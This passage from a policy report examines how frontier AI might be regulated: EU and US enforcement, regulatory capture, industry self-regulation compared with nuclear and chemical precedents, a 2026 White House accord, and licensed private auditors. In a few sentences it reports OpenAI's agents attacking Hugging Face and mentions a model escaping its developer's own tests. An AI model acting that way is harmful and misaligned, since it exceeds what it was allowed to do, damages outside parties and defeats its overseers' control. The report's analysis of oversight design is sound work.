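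The Commission, by contrast, can require access but may not have enough people to make good use of it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission has been hiring and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing. It would probably learn more from a few dozen people with the British institute's experience than from a larger group of lawyers.

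### Slow laws and sudden reversals

Regulators who act too early may hold back useful work or drive it abroad, and those who wait expose the public to harm. Chesterman's examples are the American restrictions on stem-cell research in 2001, after which the country fell behind, and the world's two decades of inaction over social media.

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, but didn't gain the power to enforce it against general-purpose models until more than five years later. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face about three weeks before that power took effect. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* quotes a complaint from the Digital SME Alliance, a lobby for small European technology firms, that Europe's response "has been silence".

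National governments were even slower. They had until August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the parts of the Act that the Commission does not. More than a year after the deadline, six countries had named none and another ten had made only provisional decisions, according to 72news.ru. The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

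Most of the delay came from writing the law and setting up the bodies to enforce it. The AI Office sent its first requests within weeks of getting its powers. Because legislation can't be hurried, this is an argument for passing broad powers before an emergency, even if officials rarely use them.

In the United States, the problem is that policy depends heavily on who is president. In October 2023 Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked the order, and with it the requirement, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The US AI Safety Institute had signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a mission that emphasised national security, foreign models and resistance to burdensome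 foreign regulation. One of its first large studies under the new name found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek far easier to misuse than American ones.

Britain also renamed its institute in February 2025, replacing "Safety" with "Security", but its testing programme continued. In America the testing agreements also survived the change, but the legal duty to report results ended. By June 2026 the US government had partly reversed course with an order that invited companies to submit to review but didn't require it.

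On 4 October 2026 Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it, and its other leaders include Ferguson and senior Pentagon and personnel officials. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) reports that the force has 120 days to examine the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend a role for the federal government. It will also look at how companies report hacks and other incidents, and at what agencies can do under existing law. At its first meeting, at the end of October, it discussed, among other things, whether AI companies can be held to account under current liability law. Its report is due around the start of February 2027, so there is little output to judge yet.

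The force's mandate gives some cause for concern because it must both keep America ahead in AI and protect Americans from it. In an interview quoted by Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high" and argued that being first would help the country deal with the other risks. That may be true, but companies in a race reason the same way. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar double role, promoting nuclear power while regulating its safety, and Congress split it up in 1974 partly because critics thought it put promotion ahead of safety.

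### How an industry captures its regulator

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler gave the standard explanation in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Suppose a rule would raise the profits of five companies by $100 million each, at a cost of $5 to each of 100 million customers. The companies gain as much in total as the customers lose. But each company can afford to hire lobbyists, while no customer will spend a day fighting over $5, so legislators hear mainly from the companies and pass the rule.

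Bruce Yandle, another economist, added in 1983 that such rules do best when respectable people also support them. His example was the ban on Sunday liquor sales in parts of the American South. Baptists argued for it publicly on moral grounds, and bootleggers (illegal sellers) profited because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The two groups did not need to coordinate.

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that prefers private governance to regulation, applies this account to AI. People worried about catastrophe are the Baptists, and large developers are the bootleggers. Officials don't understand the technology well enough to write rules alone, so they rely on the companies' experts, who can draft definitions that suit their employers. The companies also have a motive to do this, because their lead is insecure. R Street cites research in which five or six companies have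 taken turns in the lead, with about ten more close behind, and says that quality-adjusted prices have fallen by around 80% since 2023.

These figures show why a leading company would want protection, but not that it has obtained any. R Street's alternative, competition among private rule-makers, is also open to capture, because a developer that can choose its own inspector has more direct influence over that inspector than over a government official.

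An industry can also capture a government by persuading it to do nothing, although the Baptist and bootlegger story assumes that captured regulators produce too many rules. For the main study of capture in AI, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favoured some goals at the expense of others. They most often described companies steering the agenda (in 15 interviews), followed by direct advocacy (13), influence over academics (10) and control of information (9). The study records what experts believed before the incidents of 2026, and it didn't measure how much influence companies actually had.

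### When developers ask for rules

In September 2026 both leading American developers asked for government action. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Amodei proposed that the industry slow down and that the government exempt certain safety discussions from antitrust law, which normally forbids competitors to coordinate. His November essay went further and asked for binding rules.

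Ferguson said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption together. He thought they wanted barriers to protect them from new competitors, as The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few companies with common commercial interests shouldn't write the rules under the protection of an antitrust waiver.

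The barrier they fear could come from a fixed testing cost. If testing a model costs $20 million whatever the size of the company, a developer with sales of $20 billion spends a thousandth of its revenue on testing, while a start-up with sales of $40 million spends half. The large company could therefore support a rule requiring the tests and benefit from it.

But a company that sincerely wanted to slow down would make the same request, because a rule that binds everyone removes the fear of being overtaken. Ferguson himself described competition among developers as "pretty ferocious" in August. Fierce competition makes a barrier more valuable to the leaders, but it also makes being careful alone harder for any of them, so we can't infer their motive from it.

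The companies' conduct is better evidence. Anthropic delayed its own training in November when no law required it to, which is hard to explain as an attempt to keep out start-ups. OpenAI's record is more mixed. In 2022 it lobbied the EU to keep general-purpose systems like its own out of the AI Act's high-risk category. TIME revealed this in June 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive was publicly calling for regulation. Chesterman sees this pattern across the industry, with companies accepting regulation in theory but opposing specific proposals.

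The antitrust waiver deserves more suspicion than the request for rules. A safety law lets elected officials decide how much companies should slow down, whereas a waiver could let the companies decide, and a cartel would also want an agreement to release fewer new products. Antitrust experts say existing law already allows some coordination against catastrophic risks, and OpenAI's chief lobbyist said he saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety with Anthropic and Google. An agreement to slow down, however, might well need one.

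Ferguson isn't neutral either. He is investigating AI companies at the FTC while serving as a vice chair of the force meant to keep America in the lead, and the administration he serves in has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal AI legislation. It is convenient for such an administration to treat requests for regulation as a plot against competition.

Legislators can't know Amodei's motives, and they don't need to. They can exempt small firms from expensive paperwork, as California did by limiting its heaviest duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But a small company could still build something dangerous, so the exemption should end when a model passes a defined level of ability, whoever made it. Legislators can also have public testers set that threshold instead of borrowing one from a company that already meets it. A developer that wants restraint should be able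 to support such a law, and its lobbyists' response to the draft would be better evidence of its motives than another essay from its chief executive.

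## When do voluntary networks hold their members to safety rules?

The Trump administration is suspicious of developers who ask for rules, and Congress has passed none, so American developers who want common rules mostly have to make their own. A voluntary network has no authority above its members, so any penalty has to come from other members, from customers and insurers who watch them, or from a government that might step in if the network fails.

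### How members keep each other honest

Suppose membership of a safety network is worth $5 million a year to a company, because other members warn it about new dangers and customers trust the network's name. Following the rules costs $3 million a year, so an honest member gains $2 million a year, or $20 million over ten years. A member that secretly ignores the rules gains $5 million a year until the others find out and expel it, and nothing after that. If they catch it after one year, it gains only $5 million over the ten years, less than if it had followed the rules. If they take more than four years, it gains more by cheating.

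Peer inspection helps because it shortens the time that cheating goes undetected. But inspection can't sustain a network if following its rules burdens companies more than membership benefits them, since they would do better to stay outside. It also does little to deter a company that thinks only the next two years matter, because that company gains 4 from honesty and 5 from a single year of cheating. A developer that expects someone to win the AI race soon is in much the same position.

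Members have a further reason to watch each other when the public judges a whole industry by its worst company, or when one more accident might bring harsher laws. But a careless company also benefits from the industry's good reputation as long as the others are careful. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, lists this free riding alongside two other problems: adverse selection, in which the worst companies are the most eager to join, and moral hazard, in which they relax once they have joined.

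Some networks have overcome these problems for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom identified eight design principles common to long-lasting systems for sharing pastures, forests and irrigation water. Five matter most here. Everyone knows who is a member, and the people who live under the rules can help change them. The monitors are members or answer to the members. Penalties start small and rise with repeated offences. Outside governments leave the members free to organise.

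One of Ostrom's examples is the Swiss village of Törbel, where a farmer could send only as many cows to the summer pasture as he could feed through the winter. The official who fined offenders kept half of each fine. Any neighbour could count a farmer's cows, but an AI company's rivals can't easily check what precautions it takes.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Other operators realised that another accident at any plant might turn the public against all of them. "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee," the head of Detroit Edison told his fellow chief executives. The political scientist Joseph Rees took the title of the main study of what followed, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), from this remark. In December 1979 the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO),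 with a budget of $11 million a year according to Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety*.

INPO sends inspectors, including experienced staff on loan from other operators, to every American nuclear plant to examine its equipment, procedures, training and managers. It then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) reports more than 1,200 of these reviews since 1980, an average of over 16 per plant.

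Once a year, INPO's president showed a room of chief executives the grades, company by company. One executive told Rees that those at the top would "puff up" while those at the bottom felt uneasy, and called the method "management by embarrassment". The executives had spent their careers competing for the top job, and none wanted his peers to see him as a poor performer.

INPO shares its detailed reports less widely than its grades. It first sent the reports to the whole industry, hoping to shame bad operators, but Rees noticed that inspectors were softening their criticism because chief executives worried about the risks of such reports. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner. James Ellis, who later ran INPO, said this led to franker discussions. The public sees very little of these reports, which is uncomfortable, but published reports that left out the worst problems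 wouldn't be much use either.

Taylor and Wolak illustrate INPO's power with the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Inspectors found that managers weren't enforcing standards, and found serious problems again a year later. A stern letter and a private meeting with the chief executive didn't solve the problems. INPO formed an industry panel, which criticised the senior managers so harshly that the company's board pushed them into early retirement. Their successors made the changes.

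Taylor and Wolak don't mention that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety agency, had ordered the Peach Bottom plant to shut down in 1987 after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. The company couldn't sell power from the plant until it satisfied the NRC, so its board had a strong reason to listen to INPO.

Insurance adds to the pressure. If an accident costs more than the responsible plant's own insurance covers, federal law makes the other reactor owners contribute. Devanney, who writes a pro-nuclear newsletter, says a plant outside INPO would find insurance nearly impossible to get. Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, also lists insurance rates among the things that hold members to account.

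American plants have improved. In the early 1970s they produced less than half of the electricity they could have produced by running all the time, and by 2010 they produced about 91%. Unplanned shutdowns also became rarer. It is hard to tell how much INPO contributed, because every operator joined and there are no non-members to compare them with. Taylor and Wolak also credit new NRC rules, mergers that put more plants under experienced operators, and pricing that rewarded plants for staying open. For years, both INPO and the NRC missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. By the time workers discovered it in 2002, acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

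### The chemical industry's softer version

Chemical companies also had to repair their reputation after a disaster. In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and industry polls found that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association created a programme called Responsible Care and made it compulsory for its members, who numbered about 180 by the late 1990s.

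The programme had six codes with more than 100 recommended practices, but each company set its own targets. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies graded themselves once a year, and the association did not require anyone outside to check the grades. One of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had never expelled a member for breaking the codes.

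In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked. They used a federal register in which factories must report the toxic chemicals they release. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Of these firms, 130 belonged to the program in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because a pound of arsenic does more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much each facility would be expected to pollute given its size and type of product, and measured how far it was above or below that level, so that a large factory wouldn't look dirty simply because it was large.

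Dirtier firms were more likely to join Responsible Care, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. But when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so its result is not very informative. The study is fairly good evidence that membership didn't speed up firms' improvement, but weak evidence that it slowed them down.

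The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over those years. King and Lenox suggest that the programme, which was meant to improve its members, may have helped by drawing critics' attention to the companies outside it.

One objection to the study is that companies might have joined because they were struggling to reduce pollution and wanted help, which would make the programme look less effective than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 firms between 1988 and 2001. For each plant, they predicted whether its owner would join from the circumstances of the owner's other plants. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey, for example, might make Dow more likely to join, but shouldn't by itself change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. If pollution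 in Louisiana does change, membership is a more likely cause.

Researchers found that membership did not reduce pollution on average. In several versions of the analysis, it increased plants' toxicity-weighted air pollution, relative to output, by 7–9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting this pollution by about 6% a year, so this increase offset roughly a year of progress.

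These results concern the old version of Responsible Care. In *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002), an industry representative answered the criticism by pointing to a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification.

### What the nuclear operators had

Both industries had a frightening accident, a shared reputation and a trade body that wrote detailed standards, so those three things evidently aren't enough to hold members to safety rules. INPO also had inspectors who didn't work for the plant they were inspecting, grades that rivals could see, and a regulator, the NRC, that it could turn to. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. They conclude that self-regulation probably needs penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge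 a company and don't compete with it.

The operators also had easier conditions than frontier AI developers do. Ellis points out that they mostly served separate regions, used nearly identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect. An engineer from another company could walk around a plant without learning anything that would hurt its owner. Frontier developers compete for the same customers, and a rival's engineer who spent a week with an unreleased model might learn a great deal.

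Even among nuclear operators, competition could weaken this discipline. Taylor and Wolak worried about this in 2012 because more plants had begun to sell power on open markets. A plant that costs $15 per megawatt-hour to run might earn $3,000 per megawatt-hour during a shortage, so its operator would be strongly tempted to postpone a safety shutdown.

### Five promises about AI

Frontier developers, or people who work for them, have made several promises of this kind since 2023.

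| Promise | Who inspects | Who sees the results | What a defector loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in July 2023 | Nobody | Members share some warnings with each other | Those warnings |
| White House commitments of 2023 | Nobody, though outsiders can study what companies publish | Anyone, if the company publishes them | Some reputation |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter of July 2026 | Nobody | There are no results | Nothing, because employees signed it, not companies |
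| Pledges of September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators | Outsiders working inside the company | The company and the evaluators, and others if the terms allow | Reputation, and a reason for rivals to keep their own pledges |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | An internal team and an auditor the company hires | A committee of the company's board | Reputation, and perhaps goodwill in Washington |

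Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It publishes guidance on testing, and in 2025 its members agreed to tell each other about threats and weaknesses they discovered. Sharing this information makes membership valuable, much as INPO's accident reports do. But the Forum doesn't inspect or grade its members, so a company could receive the warnings and neglect its own precautions without the others knowing.

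Of the five, only the 2023 White House commitments have a systematic record. Fifteen companies signed that year, and Apple followed in 2024. They made eight promises, including to have outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses, to protect model weights and to report what their models could do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues broke these promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

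The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The government had not set up a way to monitor whether companies kept their word.

The study shows that the public often couldn't tell whether a company had kept its promises, the same condition that let polluters hide inside Responsible Care. A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company might sensibly keep its defences against thieves secret. Some signatories also hardly train models at all.

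The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores. This may reflect their wealth rather than their membership, since they are also some of the richest companies on the list and have more staff to do safety work and write about it. Meta was a member and still scored zero on protecting model weights.

In the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, senior employees of several leading developers asked the American government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The letter bound nobody, but it suggests that these employees doubted their companies could slow down alone.

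In his essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. This comes closest to INPO's inspections. Evaluators on site can learn much more than they could from press releases, because they can ask an engineer why a test failed and may notice when managers shorten the next one.

The usefulness of the pledges will depend on their terms. INPO's experience suggests that evaluators don't need to publish everything, and that engineers may speak more freely when evaluators keep some findings private. But secrecy worked for INPO because it could show a company's grade to its rivals or go to the NRC. An evaluator who can warn only the company's own managers has little recourse if they ignore the warning, and even less if the company can end the arrangement at will.

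### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, also called xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should prevent models from breaking into other systems.
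2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers and receives their reports.

This structure is more serious than that of the 2023 commitments because it gives particular people the job of checking. According to CNA (2026), the companies met officials from Trump's Super Intelligence Force on 3 December and agreed to a timetable. By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce how they will introduce the controls. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the same day. The auditors will therefore start work before the minimum standards are due, although they might help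 to improve them.

Companies that miss these dates face no legal penalty. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The text says only that it may make sense to turn the measures into law "over time", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Nuclear operators cooperated with INPO knowing that the NRC could close their plants, whereas the government behind this accord has told the AI companies that it would rather not regulate them.

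A more practical weakness is that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. INPO's grades embarrassed executives because the same organisation had judged everyone's plants. If one AI company's auditor is stricter than another's, the better company may get the worse report. The companies have promised to meet regularly to set standards, which could eventually fix this. But the reports go to each company's own board, so a laggard won't have to face its rivals.

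The accord may have more force than its text suggests. A developer that advertised its compliance without a working auditor would risk a deception case from the Federal Trade Commission. Congress is also considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains similar requirements, so a visible failure could help turn the promises into law. Both possibilities depend on outsiders discovering that a developer has not complied.

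### When restraint looks like a cartel

American antitrust law lets a company slow down for its own reasons but restricts agreements between competitors to do so. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of customers. They say the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, so that customers would get less for their money. Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly backed Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. They also cite the July letter.

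The plaintiffs argue that the law does "not permit competitors to decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for rules, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Nor do they object to a company slowing down on its own, which would cover a pause like the one OpenAI began that month.

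They may have trouble proving that three executives who praised a rival's essay had made an agreement with him. But they rely on an old legal principle. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable, even where safety was at stake. AI companies that agreed to release models more slowly would have to explain why their case was different.

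Common tests and shared warnings are easier to defend under antitrust law because they don't directly limit what anyone sells, but Crowell & Moring warn that the regular meetings under the accord may still raise antitrust concerns. King and Lenox describe a similar problem in the chemical industry, where antitrust rules limited the penalties a trade association could impose. Ostrom's villagers could fine a neighbour for grazing too many cows, but companies that jointly punished a rival for moving too fast might be taken to court.

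The waiver Amodei requested would cover only "certain kinds of safety conversations". It would let developers compare dangers and discuss a slower pace, but it wouldn't necessarily let them penalise a company that broke its commitments. The nuclear operators didn't have to do all the punishing themselves, because INPO could take its findings to the NRC. AI developers could do the same by agreeing on tests and giving the results to a public agency, which would decide what to do about a dangerous model. That agency would need the power to stop a release, and the United States has no agency with that power.

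## Can private auditors licensed by the state do the checking?

An American agency with the power to stop a model's release would still need people who could tell a dangerous model from a harmless one, and frontier developers can pay those people more than a government can. Some reformers therefore want the state to license private bodies to do the testing, much as it licenses accountants. These bodies are called licensed verifiers or, in some laws, independent verification organisations.

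### A market in regulators

Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic the following year, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). The government sets a required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits. Each developer must buy oversight from one of them. The private regulator writes detailed rules for its clients and checks that they follow them, while the government checks whether the regulator achieves the required outcome.

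Suppose the government wants to stop every model from giving beginners serious help with making a nerve agent. One regulator might require a filter on the model's answers, and another might make developers confirm the identity of anyone who asks detailed questions about toxic chemicals. The government could accept both approaches as long as they worked. Clark and Hadfield expect competition to produce better tools and cheaper oversight, since a regulator that could do in two days what took its rivals two months would win clients. The government sets the level of public protection that every regulator has to reach, so regulators are not meant to compete over it.

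At least one sceptic of regulation has come to support the idea. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had long wanted to leave AI regulation to industry but called for a market in AI testing companies in 2024, according to *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a longer statement of the proposal that Hadfield and Clark later updated. But the paper also says that such markets won't work in all circumstances.

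Private auditors would probably struggle with rare disasters. A government can count the crashes of self-driving cars every year and see which auditor's clients have too many. But if no auditor's clients have yet caused a catastrophe, the government can't tell from the count which auditors are good and which have been lucky. It would have to judge their methods instead, which requires much of the expertise it was hoping to do without.

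### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a version that developers could choose to join. Ball, who went on to advise the White House on AI, would reward them with protection from some lawsuits. His scheme has six steps:

1. A legislature authorises a government commission to license private bodies that have technical and legal expertise and are independent of the industry.
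2. A developer that wants to join picks one of these bodies, which certifies it if it meets the body's published standards for safety and security.
3. The developer gains protection from tort claims (civil lawsuits over harm) when its customers misuse its models.
4. The private body audits the developer about once a year and can withdraw the protection if the developer breaks the standards. Recklessness, deceit or gross negligence also ends it.
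5. The commission periodically audits each private body and decides whether to renew its licence.
6. If a private body has been negligent, for example by ignoring a developer's violations, the commission can revoke its licence. Every developer that relied on its certificate then loses its protection.

The protection doesn't cover a model that escapes from its developer's own tests, so OpenAI would still have been liable for the attack on Hugging Face. But protected developers may take less care to prevent misuse by customers.

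Ball expects the private bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and ways of verifying compliance. He would have them certify companies rather than individual models, partly because developers update their models almost weekly. The bodies could also pass safety information between developers, who might break antitrust law by sharing it directly.

### Shopping for a lenient auditor

A developer that chooses its own auditor has a reason to choose one that will approve it. Both schemes rely on the threat of losing a licence to stop auditors from competing on leniency. Ball's scheme also gives developers a reason to avoid lax auditors, because developers who use one might lose their legal protection.

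The threat's effect depends on how likely the auditor is to be caught. Suppose an auditor makes $5 million a year in profit and could make an extra $4 million this year by going easy on its clients. If the government caught it, it would lose its licence and, with it, ten years of ordinary profits, or $50 million. Going easy then pays whenever the chance of being caught is below 8%. If the auditor also had to post a $50 million bond and would forfeit it along with the licence, going easy would pay only when that chance was below 4%.

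The government must also be willing to revoke an auditor's licence. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so one auditor might certify most of them. Under Ball's scheme, revoking that auditor's licence would expose several of the country's largest technology companies to lawsuits on the same day, so a commission might well settle for a private warning instead.

Ball's example of a working market like this is AIM, the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller companies. To join AIM, a company must hire a nominated adviser, which has to confirm that the company meets the rules and report any breaches. Advisers compete for this business. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because AIM has had scandals. Patisserie Valerie, a café chain listed there, collapsed in 2019 after it discovered that its accounts were badly wrong.

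### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to keep private auditors honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied 473 of these plants with the regulator's help and found the existing system corrupt. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but independent measurements put the true share at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

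The researchers changed the auditors' incentives at about half of the plants, chosen at random. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool, so the plant could not choose its auditor or threaten to stop paying. Other technicians repeated the measurements at a random selection of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings had been accurate. The remaining plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors.

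Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. Auditors who worked in both groups at the same time reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people. The plants also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely plants differ). Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

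The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered most. The regulator could also penalise or close a plant, and without that threat an honest report might have changed nothing.

The central pool and the assigned auditor would be easy to copy in AI. Large developers could pay into a fund, and a public agency could choose who audits whom. Random assignment might not suit an industry with so few developers and competent testers, but the agency could at least stop developers from choosing their own auditors.

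Re-checks are harder for AI models. In Gujarat, two technicians with the same instrument should get roughly the same number, but the result of a test on an AI model depends on the testers' skill and persistence. A team that misses a way around a model's safeguards may be honest, even if another team finds it. However, a developer can keep an exact copy of a model for a second team to test months later, which is impossible with smoke. A rule requiring developers to preserve every version they release would make re-checks much more useful.

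### Boeing checks its own aircraft

Delegated checking can fail even under an experienced regulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to examine every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to do much of the work on its behalf. It has done this for decades, during which flying has become far safer.

Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. During development Boeing made the software much more powerful and extended it to lower speeds, but it still relied on a single sensor. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents to the FAA detailing the change, and that key FAA engineers said they didn't know about it. Faulty sensor readings triggered the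 software on flights that crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

The people doing the checks also worked for Boeing, which wanted to sell the plane. A US House committee that investigated the crashes cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the respondents who did this work reported undue pressure. Boeing was in a hurry because its European rival, Airbus, was already selling a more fuel-efficient plane.

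AI developers are in a hurry too, and they change their products much more often than Boeing does, so a certificate may soon describe a model no longer in use. An auditor will usually learn of a change only if the developer reports it. The internal teams required by the White House accord are in much the same position as Boeing's checkers. A licensed verifier's staff should have more freedom because the developer can't promote or dismiss them, but that freedom will shrink if one developer provides half the verifier's income.

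Aviation also had advantages that AI lacks. The FAA had long-established tests and decades of accident records, and it grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash. A government can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's computers, but it can't recall one that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### Three new state laws

In 2026 two American states passed laws on outside audits of AI. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July, and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require such audits. California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September, but neither requires a developer to hire an auditor.

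| | SB 813 (California) | AB 1405 (California) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Auditors that want the state to designate them as independent verification organisations | Anyone who sells audits of the controls that California law requires for AI | Developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Who pays | A developer that chooses to hire a designated auditor | Auditors pay a registration fee, and their clients pay for the audits | The developer |
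| What is checked | The auditor's expertise, methods and independence | The auditor's independence, competence and conduct | Whether the developer complies with the law's safety and disclosure rules, and how good its internal controls are |
| From when | The state must set its criteria by 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2028, then every year |

Fathom, which Andrew Freedman runs and where Ball was a fellow, proposed SB 813, according to Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The bill began closer to Ball's idea, and an early version seems to have offered certified developers some protection in court. In the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows a recognised standard is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, so developers have less reason to volunteer. An Ohio bill would go further, as Hadfield and Freedman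 explain, because courts would presume that a verified developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side showed otherwise.

AB 1405 is mostly about conflicts of interest. Auditors can't assess their own work or assign anyone to an audit who had a significant role in the same matter at the client within the past 12 months. But the legislature weakened the bill. The versions collected in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that an earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for a year after an audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for the developer soon afterward still has a reason to be lenient.

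The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors the strongest right of access. Under the bill, the developer must grant access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, although it can require auditors to read them on its premises and take no notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue.

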